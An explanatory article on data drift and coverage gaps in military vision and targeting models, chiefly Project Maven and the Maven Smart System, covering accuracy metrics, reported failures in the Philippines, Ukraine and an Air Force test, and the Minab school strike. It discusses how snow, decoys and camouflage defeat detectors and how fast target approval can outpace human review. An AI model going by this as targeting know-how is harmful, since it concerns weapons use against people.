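# Data drift in fielded military perception and targeting models

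## How a targeting model works and why its accuracy can change

Data drift happens when a machine-learning model in use receives data that differ from the data its developers built and tested it on, or when the meaning of those data changes. In military intelligence it mostly concerns computer vision models, which search pictures and video from drones, aircraft and satellites for tanks, missile launchers, ships and other objects that a commander may want to watch or strike. These models learn from examples that people have labelled, and a model that scores well on one set of scenes may do poorly on another. Snow, a new camera, a different continent or a new camouflage pattern can make a model less accurate even though its code has not changed.

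Data drift is a harder problem for military models than for most commercial ones because ground truth arrives late, if at all. Ground truth is evidence of what was in the scene from a source other than the model. A shop learns at checkout that its software has misread a product, but a unit may never learn whether a launcher its software identified behind enemy lines was really there.

### From the sensor to the analyst

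Building a detector starts with people labelling objects in imagery. Those labels are used to build a model, which then processes new data and produces detections that humans can use. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth described this process as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, in remarks reported in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*.

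During training, software compares the model's prediction for each labelled image with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the difference. Developers normally fix the weights when training ends, so the same pixels then produce the same result each time. Engineers call running new imagery through the trained model "inference".

When a drone films a tree line with a missile launcher parked under the branches, its camera records a grid of pixel values. These values depend on altitude, viewing angle, lens, haze and sun as well as on the launcher. Software cuts the frame into pieces of the size the model expects. A typical detector then scores many overlapping regions against every class of object on its list, discards the low scores, and merges boxes that cover the same object. For each detected object, it outputs a box marking the location, a label giving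 the class, and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The launcher's label and score might be "missile launcher, 0.82".

A targeting model can normally assign only labels from a fixed list. If a vehicle's type isn't on the list, the model either labels it as something similar or classifies it as background.

An analyst then decides whether to accept the detection, correct its label, reject it or ask for another look from a different sensor. Much of the model's value is in guiding where the analyst looks first. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's public account of its programs, lists "directing analysts to abnormal or significant activity" among its models' functions. There are far too many detections for people to examine each one by hand. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) spoke of millions of detections a day and of using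 more AI to sift them. A detection may therefore pass through a second layer of software before anyone sees it. If the detector misses a launcher, the analyst has no detection to review.

### What "Maven" refers to

The best-known system of this kind is the American Project Maven, which Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created on 26 April 2017. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave a new team the narrow first task of helping people process drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to organise data labelling, obtain algorithms that detect and classify objects and raise alerts, and fit them into existing military programs in 90-day sprints. According to a story from that year on the Department of War website, the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects.

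The name "Maven" now refers to several things, so any statement about "Maven's accuracy" is ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) describes Project Maven itself as defunct. One descendant is NGA Maven, the computer-vision work on imagery and video. According to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026), NGA took over that work in January 2023, and it became a program of record, with its own place in the military budget, the same year.

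The other descendant is the Maven Smart System, a software platform from Palantir that puts detections, intelligence reports, troop locations and other data on a shared map. It has grown from a tool for identifying objects into one that also tracks targets and recommends available weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Data drift, in the sense used here, happens in the vision models, and its consequences appear in the platform.

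In late 2026 the platform belongs to the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, which was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until the department renamed it on 13 November (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). In a memo of 9 March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that administration and oversight of the system move from NGA to that office. He also wanted the platform to become a program of record by the end of September. Vincent's late-November article, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026), mentions the order but does not report that the department has completed it. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who directs the program. An anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment had become public only in August, no longer directed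 it. A vacancy would matter because someone in that chain has to answer for how well the models work after fielding.

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said the Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports those figures, along with a statement by the office's head, Cameron Stanley, that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that all the combatant commands, the regional and functional headquarters that run US operations, were using the platform by March.

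That growth itself matters for drift because each new theatre brings its own terrain, sensors and vehicles. The program began with drone video, one campaign and 38 kinds of object, and now serves headquarters responsible for the Arctic, the western Pacific and eastern Europe. NGA has since added satellite imagery and millions of labels, but good results against the Islamic State are still weak evidence of how well the models will work in these theatres.

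### Why it counts as decision support

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack a target with no further action by a person. A decision-support system gives people information or recommendations and does not itself release a weapon. As officials describe it, the Maven Smart System is a decision-support system. In a public demonstration in March 2026, according to DefenseScoop, Stanley created a detection with a few mouse clicks and moved it into a workflow. The software proposed courses of action, and the users chose one. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war and complained that viewers had come away thinking it was.

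*Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) gives an institutional reason for this design. Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, writes that Maven succeeded partly because its leaders presented AI as decision support that fit existing lines of accountability. Analysts were already personally accountable for their judgments, and they remained so when they used the software.

The category describes how a force uses a model, however, and the same detector can serve either purpose. One of NGA's objectives is to deliver vision models to the military services "for use on autonomous systems". Human review also needs enough time to be effective. Whitworth told the 2025 symposium that Army leaders wanted units to make a thousand high-quality decisions on targets in an hour. That is one every 3.6 seconds across the unit. A person who can spend several minutes on a detection may well catch a decoy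 or a misread truck, but at the faster pace more of the model's errors are likely to go unnoticed.

### Precision, recall and confidence

Two ratios describe how well a detector performs. Recall is the share of real targets in the imagery that the model finds. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are real targets of the stated kind. With TP for correct detections, FP for false ones and FN for targets missed:

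Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Low recall means that launchers go unseen. Low precision means that analysts waste time on false alarms, or that someone strikes the wrong thing.

"Accuracy" can mean either of these or something else. In an invented example, a batch of imagery contains 100 launchers. The model reports 80, of which 60 are real, so it raises 20 false alarms and misses 40 launchers. The evaluators have divided the imagery into 10,000 patches, with each launcher and each false alarm in its own patch.

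| What "accuracy" might mean | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Recall | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| F1, a standard average of precision and recall | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) | 67% |
| Correct detections as a share of all detections and misses | 60 / 120 | 50% |
| Patches that the model classed correctly | 9,940 / 10,000 | 99.4% |

All five results come from the same model on the same day. The last makes the model look best but is the least useful, because nearly every patch is empty, so a program that never reported anything would score 99%. A single accuracy figure for Maven from an official or a journalist means little unless the reader knows which of these calculations produced it.

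A model's measured accuracy also depends on how strictly it is scored. Evaluators must decide how closely a box has to fit an object to count as correct, and how specific the label has to be. Pierson notes that knowing an object is a tank is often enough for general analysis, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Soviet-designed tanks with broadly similar outlines. A model could be good at recognizing tanks but still often confuse these two types.

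The operator, or whoever configures the system, sets a confidence threshold and hides detections that score below it. A higher threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. In the invented example, raising the threshold might leave 40 detections, 36 of them real. Precision would rise to 90% and recall would fall to 36%, again with no change in the model.

A score of 0.82 means an 82% chance that the label is right only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 82 of every 100 detections with that score are correct. Raw scores from neural networks are often poorly calibrated, even on familiar imagery. Developers can correct the scores using test data, but the correction is specific to those data, and a model may produce high scores on scenes unlike anything in its training. Pierson notes that there is little doctrine on how analysts and commanders should use confidence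 scores in operations. Two units could reasonably treat the same score quite differently.

### Three forms of drift

Write x for an image, or a patch of one, and y for what is really there. P(x) is how often each kind of image turns up, and P(y) is how common each class of object is. P(y|x) is the probability that a given image shows a given class: in plain words, what the image means. If f(x) is the label that the model gives to image x, then the model's accuracy, counted as the share of images it labels correctly, is

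Accuracy = Σ P(x) × P(y = f(x) | x)

with the sum running over all the images the model might receive. This is an average of how often the model is right on each kind of image, weighted by how often that kind comes up. After training, f is fixed. Both of the other terms belong to the world outside the model, and either can move.

A change in P(x), which statisticians call covariate shift, means that the model receives different kinds of images but the correct label for any given image stays the same. This can happen when winter comes or a squadron gets a new infrared camera. A skilled analyst might still recognise a launcher under snow, but a model trained on few or no snowy images may not, because its weights reflect the pixel patterns in its training data.

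A change in P(y), called label shift or prior shift, means that some classes become rarer or more common while each class looks as it did before. It mainly affects precision. In another invented example, a model finds 90% of launchers and raises a false alarm on 1% of patches without one. In 10,000 patches with 1,000 launchers, it makes 900 correct detections and 90 false ones, for a precision of 91%. If the enemy then withdraws all but 100 launchers, the model makes 90 correct detections and 99 false ones, and precision drops to 48%. Recall is still 90%, but analysts now find that about half of the detections they receive are wrong, and they could easily conclude that the model has broken.

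Confidence scores can become inaccurate in the same way. Suppose that when one patch in ten held a launcher, a patch scored at 0.80 had an 80% chance of holding one. If only one patch in a hundred holds a launcher, the chance at that score falls to about 27% by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities.

A change in P(y|x) is called concept drift, and it means that the same image now tends to have a different correct label. For example, an army that used to park real launchers in forest clearings may start filling the clearings with good inflatable copies. The images look the same as before, but most of them now show decoys. Friendly troops may also capture and drive enemy tanks, so an outline that once indicated a hostile vehicle no longer does. This form of drift is the hardest to detect from imagery alone. Statistical tests that compare incoming images with older ones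 can detect the arrival of snow, but they reveal little when the images look the same and only the correct labels have changed, so someone has to obtain ground truth.

The three forms overlap. When launchers become rarer, the mix of images changes too, and an ambiguous blur that was probably a launcher last month is probably a lorry now. An adversary that brings in a new vehicle under new netting in a new season causes all three forms at once. The categories are most useful for diagnosing a particular failure, by asking whether the images are different, the targets are rarer, or the same picture now represents a different object.

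### Drift and coverage gaps

Some failures that look like drift are caused by coverage gaps rather than by any change. A coverage gap is a condition that was missing or rare in the training and test data, so the model was never shown to work in it. If the developers had no imagery of launchers in snow, the model was already unproven in snow when they delivered it, and the first winter only exposes the weakness.

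A coverage gap means that P(x) in the training and test data was at or near zero for some kind of image that the model would receive in use. Drift means that P(x), P(y) or P(y|x) in the field has changed since the model was fielded. In both cases, the model performs worse in operations than it did in testing. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to check whether the reference data (the stored training or test data used as the standard of comparison) ever included the condition under which the model performs worse. By this test, many reported failures of military models are coverage gaps, whatever they were called at the time.

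The distinction affects who should have acted, and when. A buyer can find a coverage gap before fielding by checking the test data against each expected operating condition, but this check can't reveal a decoy that the enemy has not yet built. Pierson describes both problems in American practice. Vision models need large amounts of labelled data, including unusual cases and examples with no target in them, but secrecy rules keep much of the relevant imagery from developers. Acquisition procedures then treat the finished model as static software, so approval processes "freeze models in time" while adversaries change their equipment.

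Drift can also expose a gap in a model's training data. When a unit moves from the desert to the Arctic, for example, its detector receives different images, and the training data may not have included any like them.

### The same model in clear weather and in snow

A small calculation shows how far a headline figure can fall with no change to the model. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a detector labels vehicles correctly 80% of the time in clear weather and 30% of the time in snow, and that 10% of its images are snowy. Its overall accuracy is

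0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 30% = 72% + 3% = 75%

The unit then moves north, or winter sets in, and 70% of the images are snowy:

0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 30% = 24% + 21% = 45%

Accuracy has dropped by 30 points, even though the weights and the model's performance in each kind of weather are the same. Only P(x), the distribution of input images, has changed. If s is the snowy share of images, overall accuracy is 80% − 50% × s, so each ten-point increase in s lowers overall accuracy by five points.

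The model was only 30% accurate in snow even before the drift. Drift made snow more common, so this low accuracy had a larger effect on the overall figure. Its most likely cause is a coverage gap, meaning that the training data had too few snowy scenes. If the developers had tested only in clear weather, they would have reported 80% in good faith. If they had tested on the original mix of weather, they would have reported 75%, which is the accuracy for the mix but not for either kind of weather alone. A commander about to operate in snow needed the 30% figure, and only a report that broke accuracy down by condition would have included it.

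The overall accuracy figure also doesn't identify the cause of a decline. Suppose it falls from 75% to 57%. The cause could be more snow, if snowy conditions rose from 10% to 46% of cases, or new camouflage that cut clear-weather accuracy from 80% to 60% while the weather stayed the same. More training images of snow might help in the first case but wouldn't help with the camouflage. To find the cause, someone has to sort the results by weather and check them against ground truth.

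## Reported accuracy losses in Maven and other targeting systems

Reporters have described losses in real systems about as large as the one in the invented snow example. Most of the public figures on Maven come from one of them, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg News, who published a magazine article on the program in 2024 and a book, *Project Maven*, in 2026. These are the main public cases:

| Case | Reported figures | What differed | Likeliest fault |
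| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maven, published 2024 | About 60% overall and under 30% in adverse conditions; human analysts 84% | Weather or visibility | Coverage gap, or imagery too poor for anyone |
| Maven, Afghanistan to the Philippines | 70%, then 30% or lower | Background and objects | Coverage gap, exposed by the move |
| Maven, Ukraine, 2022 | 10–30%, rising after retraining | Snow, tanks, battle damage | Coverage gap, exposed by the move |
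| Air Force experimental model, 2021 | About 25%, when the model's own estimate was 90% | Sensor, angle, number of missiles | Coverage gap, in a test |
| Minab school strike, 2026 | None | A military site had become a school | Stale target record |

### Maven against human analysts

Human analysts correctly identified objects 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven's rate dropped below 30% in adverse conditions, such as bad weather or poor visibility. Livingstone (2026) reports these figures in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

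The analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. Manson's 2024 article opens with an exercise from that summer at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, and OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the passage. A program scanned satellite images, suggested a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After they agreed, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise showed that the links between the software, the soldiers and the launcher worked, but a test on one old tank at a home base is very little evidence of accuracy.

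The 60% figure is not defined. "Correctly identify" most naturally means the share of objects that the model named correctly, which is closer to recall than to precision. If so, the figure does not account for false alarms. The number of images is also missing. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 24-point gap if the analysts and the model had each judged 100 objects, but it easily could if they had each judged 20. The bad-weather figure is probably based on fewer images than the overall one, since it covers only part of the test.

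Nor has anyone published the mix of conditions behind the 60%. Suppose, as an illustration, that Maven scored 30% in adverse conditions and that a quarter of the images were adverse. It must then have scored 70% on the rest:

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

If half the images were adverse, it must have scored 90% on the rest:

0.50 × 90% + 0.50 × 30% = 60%

The same two published numbers could therefore come from a model that is mediocre in good weather or from one whose accuracy in good weather is higher than the analysts' overall accuracy.

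The published figures include no separate human score for bad weather, though people also see less through fog. Without analysts' results on the same images, it's unclear whether Maven's disadvantage grew in those conditions or stayed at about 24 points. Those results would also help explain Maven's errors. If analysts could still identify most of the objects, the most likely cause is a coverage gap. If they failed too, the images may have held too little information. Nothing in the published figures suggests that the model once did well in bad weather and then got worse, so they aren't evidence of drift over time.

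Comparisons with humans are rare. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to say whether its algorithms were better or worse than humans, partly because it had no human baseline. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, describes one direct comparison. Just before a drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd 40 seconds after he had walked into view. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This comparison covers only one clip and measures detection time rather than accuracy.

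Public accounts since 2024 have covered speed much more than accuracy. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, cites an assessment of the corps's exercises in 2023 and 2024, which found that about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The institute says the platform has improved dramatically since, but it gives no newer detection rate to compare with the 60%. That figure is now at least two years old, and the program keeps replacing its models, so it's a poor guide to how well Maven works today.

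### The Philippines and Ukraine

Manson's later reporting gives figures by region. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan managed only 30% after moving to the Philippines, because the people they had to find now stood out against dense green vegetation and not dry, yellowish earth. In her interview with The Wire China, Manson put the Philippine figure at "30 percent accuracy or lower" and said the objects were different as well as the background.

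If only the background changed, the models failed to recognise familiar objects in a new setting, but if the objects changed too, some may have been types the models had never learned. Neither account separates the two effects or gives a sample size, and the 70% could be a different measure from the 60% in the 2024 data.

The move to the Philippines was drift in the strict sense, but "coverage gap" is a more useful description. The models had learned mostly from footage of the Middle East, and their accuracy fell when they arrived in the new theatre rather than declining gradually over months. Checking the training data for green backgrounds could have revealed the problem in advance.

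The same problem recurred in Ukraine in 2022. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms failed to recognise tanks and objects in snow. They also failed to pick out tanks that had lost their turrets, so they could not help judge whether a strike had worked. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Models trained earlier in the Philippines failed as quickly as those trained in the desert.

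The military then gathered more satellite imagery, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. In the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes officers calling Microsoft and Amazon to demand better versions overnight. The scores began to rise, though she doesn't say by how much.

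This recovery is the best public evidence for the coverage-gap explanation. Adding the missing images seems to have helped, as it should if their absence caused the failure. However, some of the improvement may have come from choosing better models. *Point, click, destroy* reports that in 2021–22 the program cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, and nobody has published results that separate the effect of this selection from that of retraining. Any single accuracy figure for "Maven" from that time is also hard to interpret, because it could describe any of more than a thousand models.

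By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), another review of Manson's book, puts the number at about 70 targets on some days, with a record of 267. The system was clearly useful, but these figures count only what people sent on. They don't show how many real targets the models missed or how many false detections the staff discarded.

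Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Precision can't be calculated from this figure without the number of correct detections. The figure does help in weighing an argument Maven's supporters made to Manson. They said that comparing algorithms with people is unfair because an algorithm can search far more ground and leave people to check what it finds.

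In a hypothetical district of 1,000 square kilometres, 100 launchers are spread evenly. Analysts have time to search only a tenth of the district, which holds 10 launchers, and at 84% they find about 8. A model with 60% recall searches the whole district and finds 60, so its supporters are right that it finds far more. But at ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, it also raises 10,000 false alarms, and only about one detection in 170 is real. Analysts who couldn't search the whole district probably can't check 10,060 detections either, and filtering out false alarms would also lose some real launchers. Whether the model beats the analysts depends on how many real launchers are lost in cutting the detections to a number they can check, which the 60% accuracy figure doesn't measure.

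Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80% a week into the first deployment in 2017, while Kraus writes that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. The two figures may describe different places, but both could be true of the same model if the first was its recall and the second reflected its precision.

### Ships, drones and camouflage

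To prepare better for the Pacific, the program began collecting a large store of imagery of Chinese vessels in 2023. Staff later showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that a model could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be". In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), she adds that ocean spray on a drone boat's lens sometimes made the algorithm lose track of a ship.

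None of this reporting includes a percentage. A shortage of ship pictures is less likely to be the explanation, because the team had spent years collecting them. Manson told Bateman that the program had taken algorithms built to find things like tanks, for example in satellite imagery, and adapted them to run on drones. Even a large data set may lack images taken by a small, wet camera just above the water. Manson said target recognition on these drones "has not been successful", but poor accuracy is only one of the reasons. She also blamed late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone.

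A Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Livingstone says that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is an estimate of recall from someone who builds such systems, with no test described. Livingstone writes that the Pentagon's figures of 60% and 30% support his estimate. Those figures do suggest that military detectors miss many targets, but they are for Maven, a different system, and bad weather is a different problem from camouflage.

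### The Air Force's experimental model

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a failure in an experimental target-recognition program that the Air Force was testing and had not fielded. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

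The headline presents the 90% as what the AI "thought" its success rate was, so the figure is the model's own estimate and not a score from the earlier test. Simpson said only that the program did well in perfect conditions in that test. The size of the drop to 25% is therefore unknown, but the gap between the two numbers does show that the model was severely miscalibrated. If the 90% was the average confidence score, an operator who hid everything scored below 0.80 might still have seen most of the errors.

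HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that Simpson was neither surprised by the low accuracy nor most concerned about it, which fits with the misplaced confidence being the greater worry. (HotHardware also has the missiles as surface-to-air, so even the target is uncertain.)

The testers changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all at once, so there is no way to tell which change reduced accuracy. The loss was a coverage gap found before fielding rather than drift, since the model was not yet in use and they had changed the conditions themselves.

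### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States has used Maven on its largest scale yet in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. No detection rate from the campaign is public. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Manson told Hendrix that both computer vision and large language models, which work mainly with text, were in use.

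The 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days don't show how accurate the vision models were. Measuring their accuracy would require knowing how many of those targets a model had detected, how many of its other detections people rejected, and how many real targets it missed. Many of the targets were probably on lists long before the war. Dry parts of Iran may look more like Maven's early training footage than Ukraine or the Philippines did, which would make the models more accurate, while new decoys or vehicles would make them less accurate, but both effects are guesses.

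Nine months into the war, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported former officials' view that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed and that the humans behind them might be unable to keep up. Critics at a Washington hearing in September had raised the same concern about human checks, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Both groups may be right about the humans, but performing as programmed is weak evidence against drift, because a model with fixed weights is still performing as programmed when it mistakes a snow-covered launcher for a rock.

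Shabibi's (2026) investigation of an earlier campaign, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's introduction in Somalia reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The finding is a fair challenge to officials who say that AI makes strikes more precise. However, it can't isolate the detector's effect, because civilian deaths also depend on how many strikes a commander orders, under what rules and with what other intelligence.

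### The Minab school and stale target records

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the evidence published since points to an old database entry, though many people immediately suspected AI.

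The Minab school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. It was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), which cites the preliminary inquiry in tracing the error to outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Satellite images had shown the new walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings for years. Some analysts noticed these changes, but the information never reached the main database used for targeting, according to a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's investigation cited in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

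Other accounts agree that the record was out of date but differ on where the mistake occurred. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, attributes the mistake to a missed note from an analyst and unconnected systems. CNN reported that military personnel ignored database warnings that the information was old, according to Sgourdou (2026) in HuffPost Greece. These failures could all have happened, one after another.

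The accounts disagree more about AI's role. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more probable. Former officials and others familiar with the campaign said much the same to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They said the compound would have been a fixed target that people had chosen in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. By September, accounts were giving AI a larger role. Chennamkulath lists heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems and compressed timelines among the failures the investigation identified, and EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site.

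These accounts could all be true if the platform took the compound from the old record and suggested it as a target, but that is an inference, and the Pentagon's findings might contradict it. A drift explanation would require a vision model to have labelled an image of the school as a military building, and none of the accounts describes that.

The failure resembles concept drift in that the correct label for the same coordinates changed within a few years, from part of a military base to a school. But here people had entered the outdated label in a database, whereas in concept drift a model has learned the outdated link from examples. Retraining a detector would not have changed the database entry, and a detector that fails in snow would still fail after the entry was corrected.

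Vision software might still have helped. Albergotti reports that human reviewers who noticed an anomaly could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images, and that it's unclear whether anyone did. He also writes that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error. This is plausible because the changes were so visible, but it remains a guess until someone publishes how well such a check works on similar sites. Central Command, which ran the campaign, seems to favour the idea. It has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

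The official findings could settle much of this, but they were still unpublished on 23 October. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections at the earliest (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, relaying a Bloomberg story). For now, stale records are the best-supported explanation, but that explanation rests on officials' accounts of an inquiry that outsiders can't read.

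### What is missing from the public evidence

The biggest omission in these cases is that none follows one version of one model in one place over months, with ground truth at each step. Manson described "algorithmic drift" to Bateman as a tendency of algorithms to become less accurate with use. Use alone doesn't make a vision model with fixed weights less accurate, and the losses she reports from the Philippines and Ukraine came from moving models to places they hadn't been built for. There are good reasons to expect Maven's models to get worse within a theatre too, as seasons, vehicles and enemy habits change, but no publicly available figures show how quickly or by how much.

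The evidence is also less independent than the number of articles suggests. The 2024 figures, the Philippine and Ukrainian figures and the false alarms per square kilometre all reached the public through Manson's reporting. The reviews and interviews repeat her reporting, so their agreement adds little evidence that the figures are correct. Her work is detailed and often unflattering to the program, which makes it more credible than an official account of success, but it is still limited to what one reporter could access.

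Outsiders can do little to check Manson's figures. Kraus notes that Project Maven has for years been exempt from requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act, and that its budget is classified. He also raises the possibility that sources sometimes gave Manson a selective view, which could bias the figures in either direction. A team that fixed its models in Ukraine has reason to stress how bad they were before, while one still struggling with ships has reason to show a general the footage in which the destroyer was recognised.

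A useful disclosure could be short. It would give one named model version's correct detections, false alarms and misses in each kind of terrain and weather on two dates, and analysts' results on the same images. The military could leave out the locations and types of target, and outsiders could still tell whether the model had become less accurate in snow, for example, or had always performed poorly there.

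## How terrain, weather, sensors and changing targets reduce accuracy

When Maven's models reached the Philippines and Ukraine, several conditions changed together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed to the reported losses in accuracy. Researchers working with public images can change fewer conditions at once, and they know what each image shows. Their images mostly contain civilian vehicles, people or land cover, so the percentages they report are a poor forecast for any military model, but better evidence of which changes reduce accuracy most, and why.

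### Snow and cloud

A detector learns which visual features tend to occur with a vehicle in its training images, such as straight edges, a dark roof against a paler road, or a shadow along one side. Snow makes the roof and the ground the same white and rounds off the edges, while an overcast sky removes the shadow. Too few of these features may then remain for the vehicle's score to exceed the detection threshold.

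Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues (2023), in *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, flew a small drone over northern Sweden, mostly in snow, and labelled 26,313 cars in 8,450 video frames. They flew at 120 to 250 metres, where one pixel covered 11 to 22 centimetres, so a typical car was only 20 to 40 pixels long. They trained and tested two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. YOLOv5s had a recall of 34% and a precision of 54%, while YOLOv8s had a recall of 22% and a precision of 66%. On two other sets of drone images listed in the paper for comparison, YOLOv5s had a recall of 90% and 97%, though those sets also differ in height, scenery and size.

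YOLOv5s missed 66% of the cars and YOLOv8s missed 78%, even though both had trained on thousands of frames from the same snowy flights. A lack of snow in the training data therefore can't fully explain the misses. Snow probably hides some of the information the models need, since the researchers say that even people struggle to see such cars from the air. The training data also lacked variety, because the thousands of frames came from only 22 videos and showed far fewer distinct scenes. When the team added artificially altered copies of the images, recall (the share of cars found) rose from 34% to 48% for YOLOv5s and from 22% to 35% for YOLOv8s. A stricter score that also measures how closely the boxes fit the cars fell from about 30% to 24% for both, so the models found more cars but outlined them less accurately.

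Maven's detection scores in Ukrainian snow started at 10% to 30%. Extra winter footage would probably help up to a point, after which a force would need a different sensor or a closer view.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added simulated cloud to satellite and aerial pictures and asked 16 image-recognition networks what kind of scene each showed. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third of five severity levels and 15% at the fifth, where cloud covered the whole picture. At the same two levels, accuracy was 66% and 47% with simulated motion blur, and 15% and 8% with simulated electronic noise in the sensor. The levels aren't equivalent across the three defects, so these results don't prove that noise is worse than cloud in practice. Developers of Ukrainian drone software also caution that it reacts differently depending on weather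 and visibility, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*.

### Season and temperature

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, so an object's appearance depends on how warm it is compared with its surroundings. On a cold day, a person appears as a bright shape on dark ground. On a hot day, the paving may be warmer than the person, who then appears dark against a bright background. A network that has learned to recognize people as bright upright shapes then has the wrong pattern, even though the outline hasn't changed. Rain and fog also weaken the infrared signal, and puddles change what the ground reflects.

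*Seasons in Drift* (Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, 2021) measured drift using a fixed thermal camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. The researchers trained detectors to find people in 100 frames from February and tested them on 100 frames from each of three other months. The scores are mAP50, where 1 is perfect. This metric combines precision and recall across confidence thresholds and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

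| Detector trained on February | January | April | August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv5 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The camera stayed in one place, so a new location or viewing angle can't explain the fall. That makes this one of the clearer public demonstrations of drift over time, although it concerns people, not vehicles.

Temperature alone doesn't account for the pattern. The detectors scored about as badly in April as in August, although April averaged only 4.5°C, about five degrees warmer than February, and August averaged 17°C. April was also very humid, averaging 97%. Across the test images, the detectors' performance correlated weakly to moderately with temperature and humidity, and little or not at all with wind and rain.

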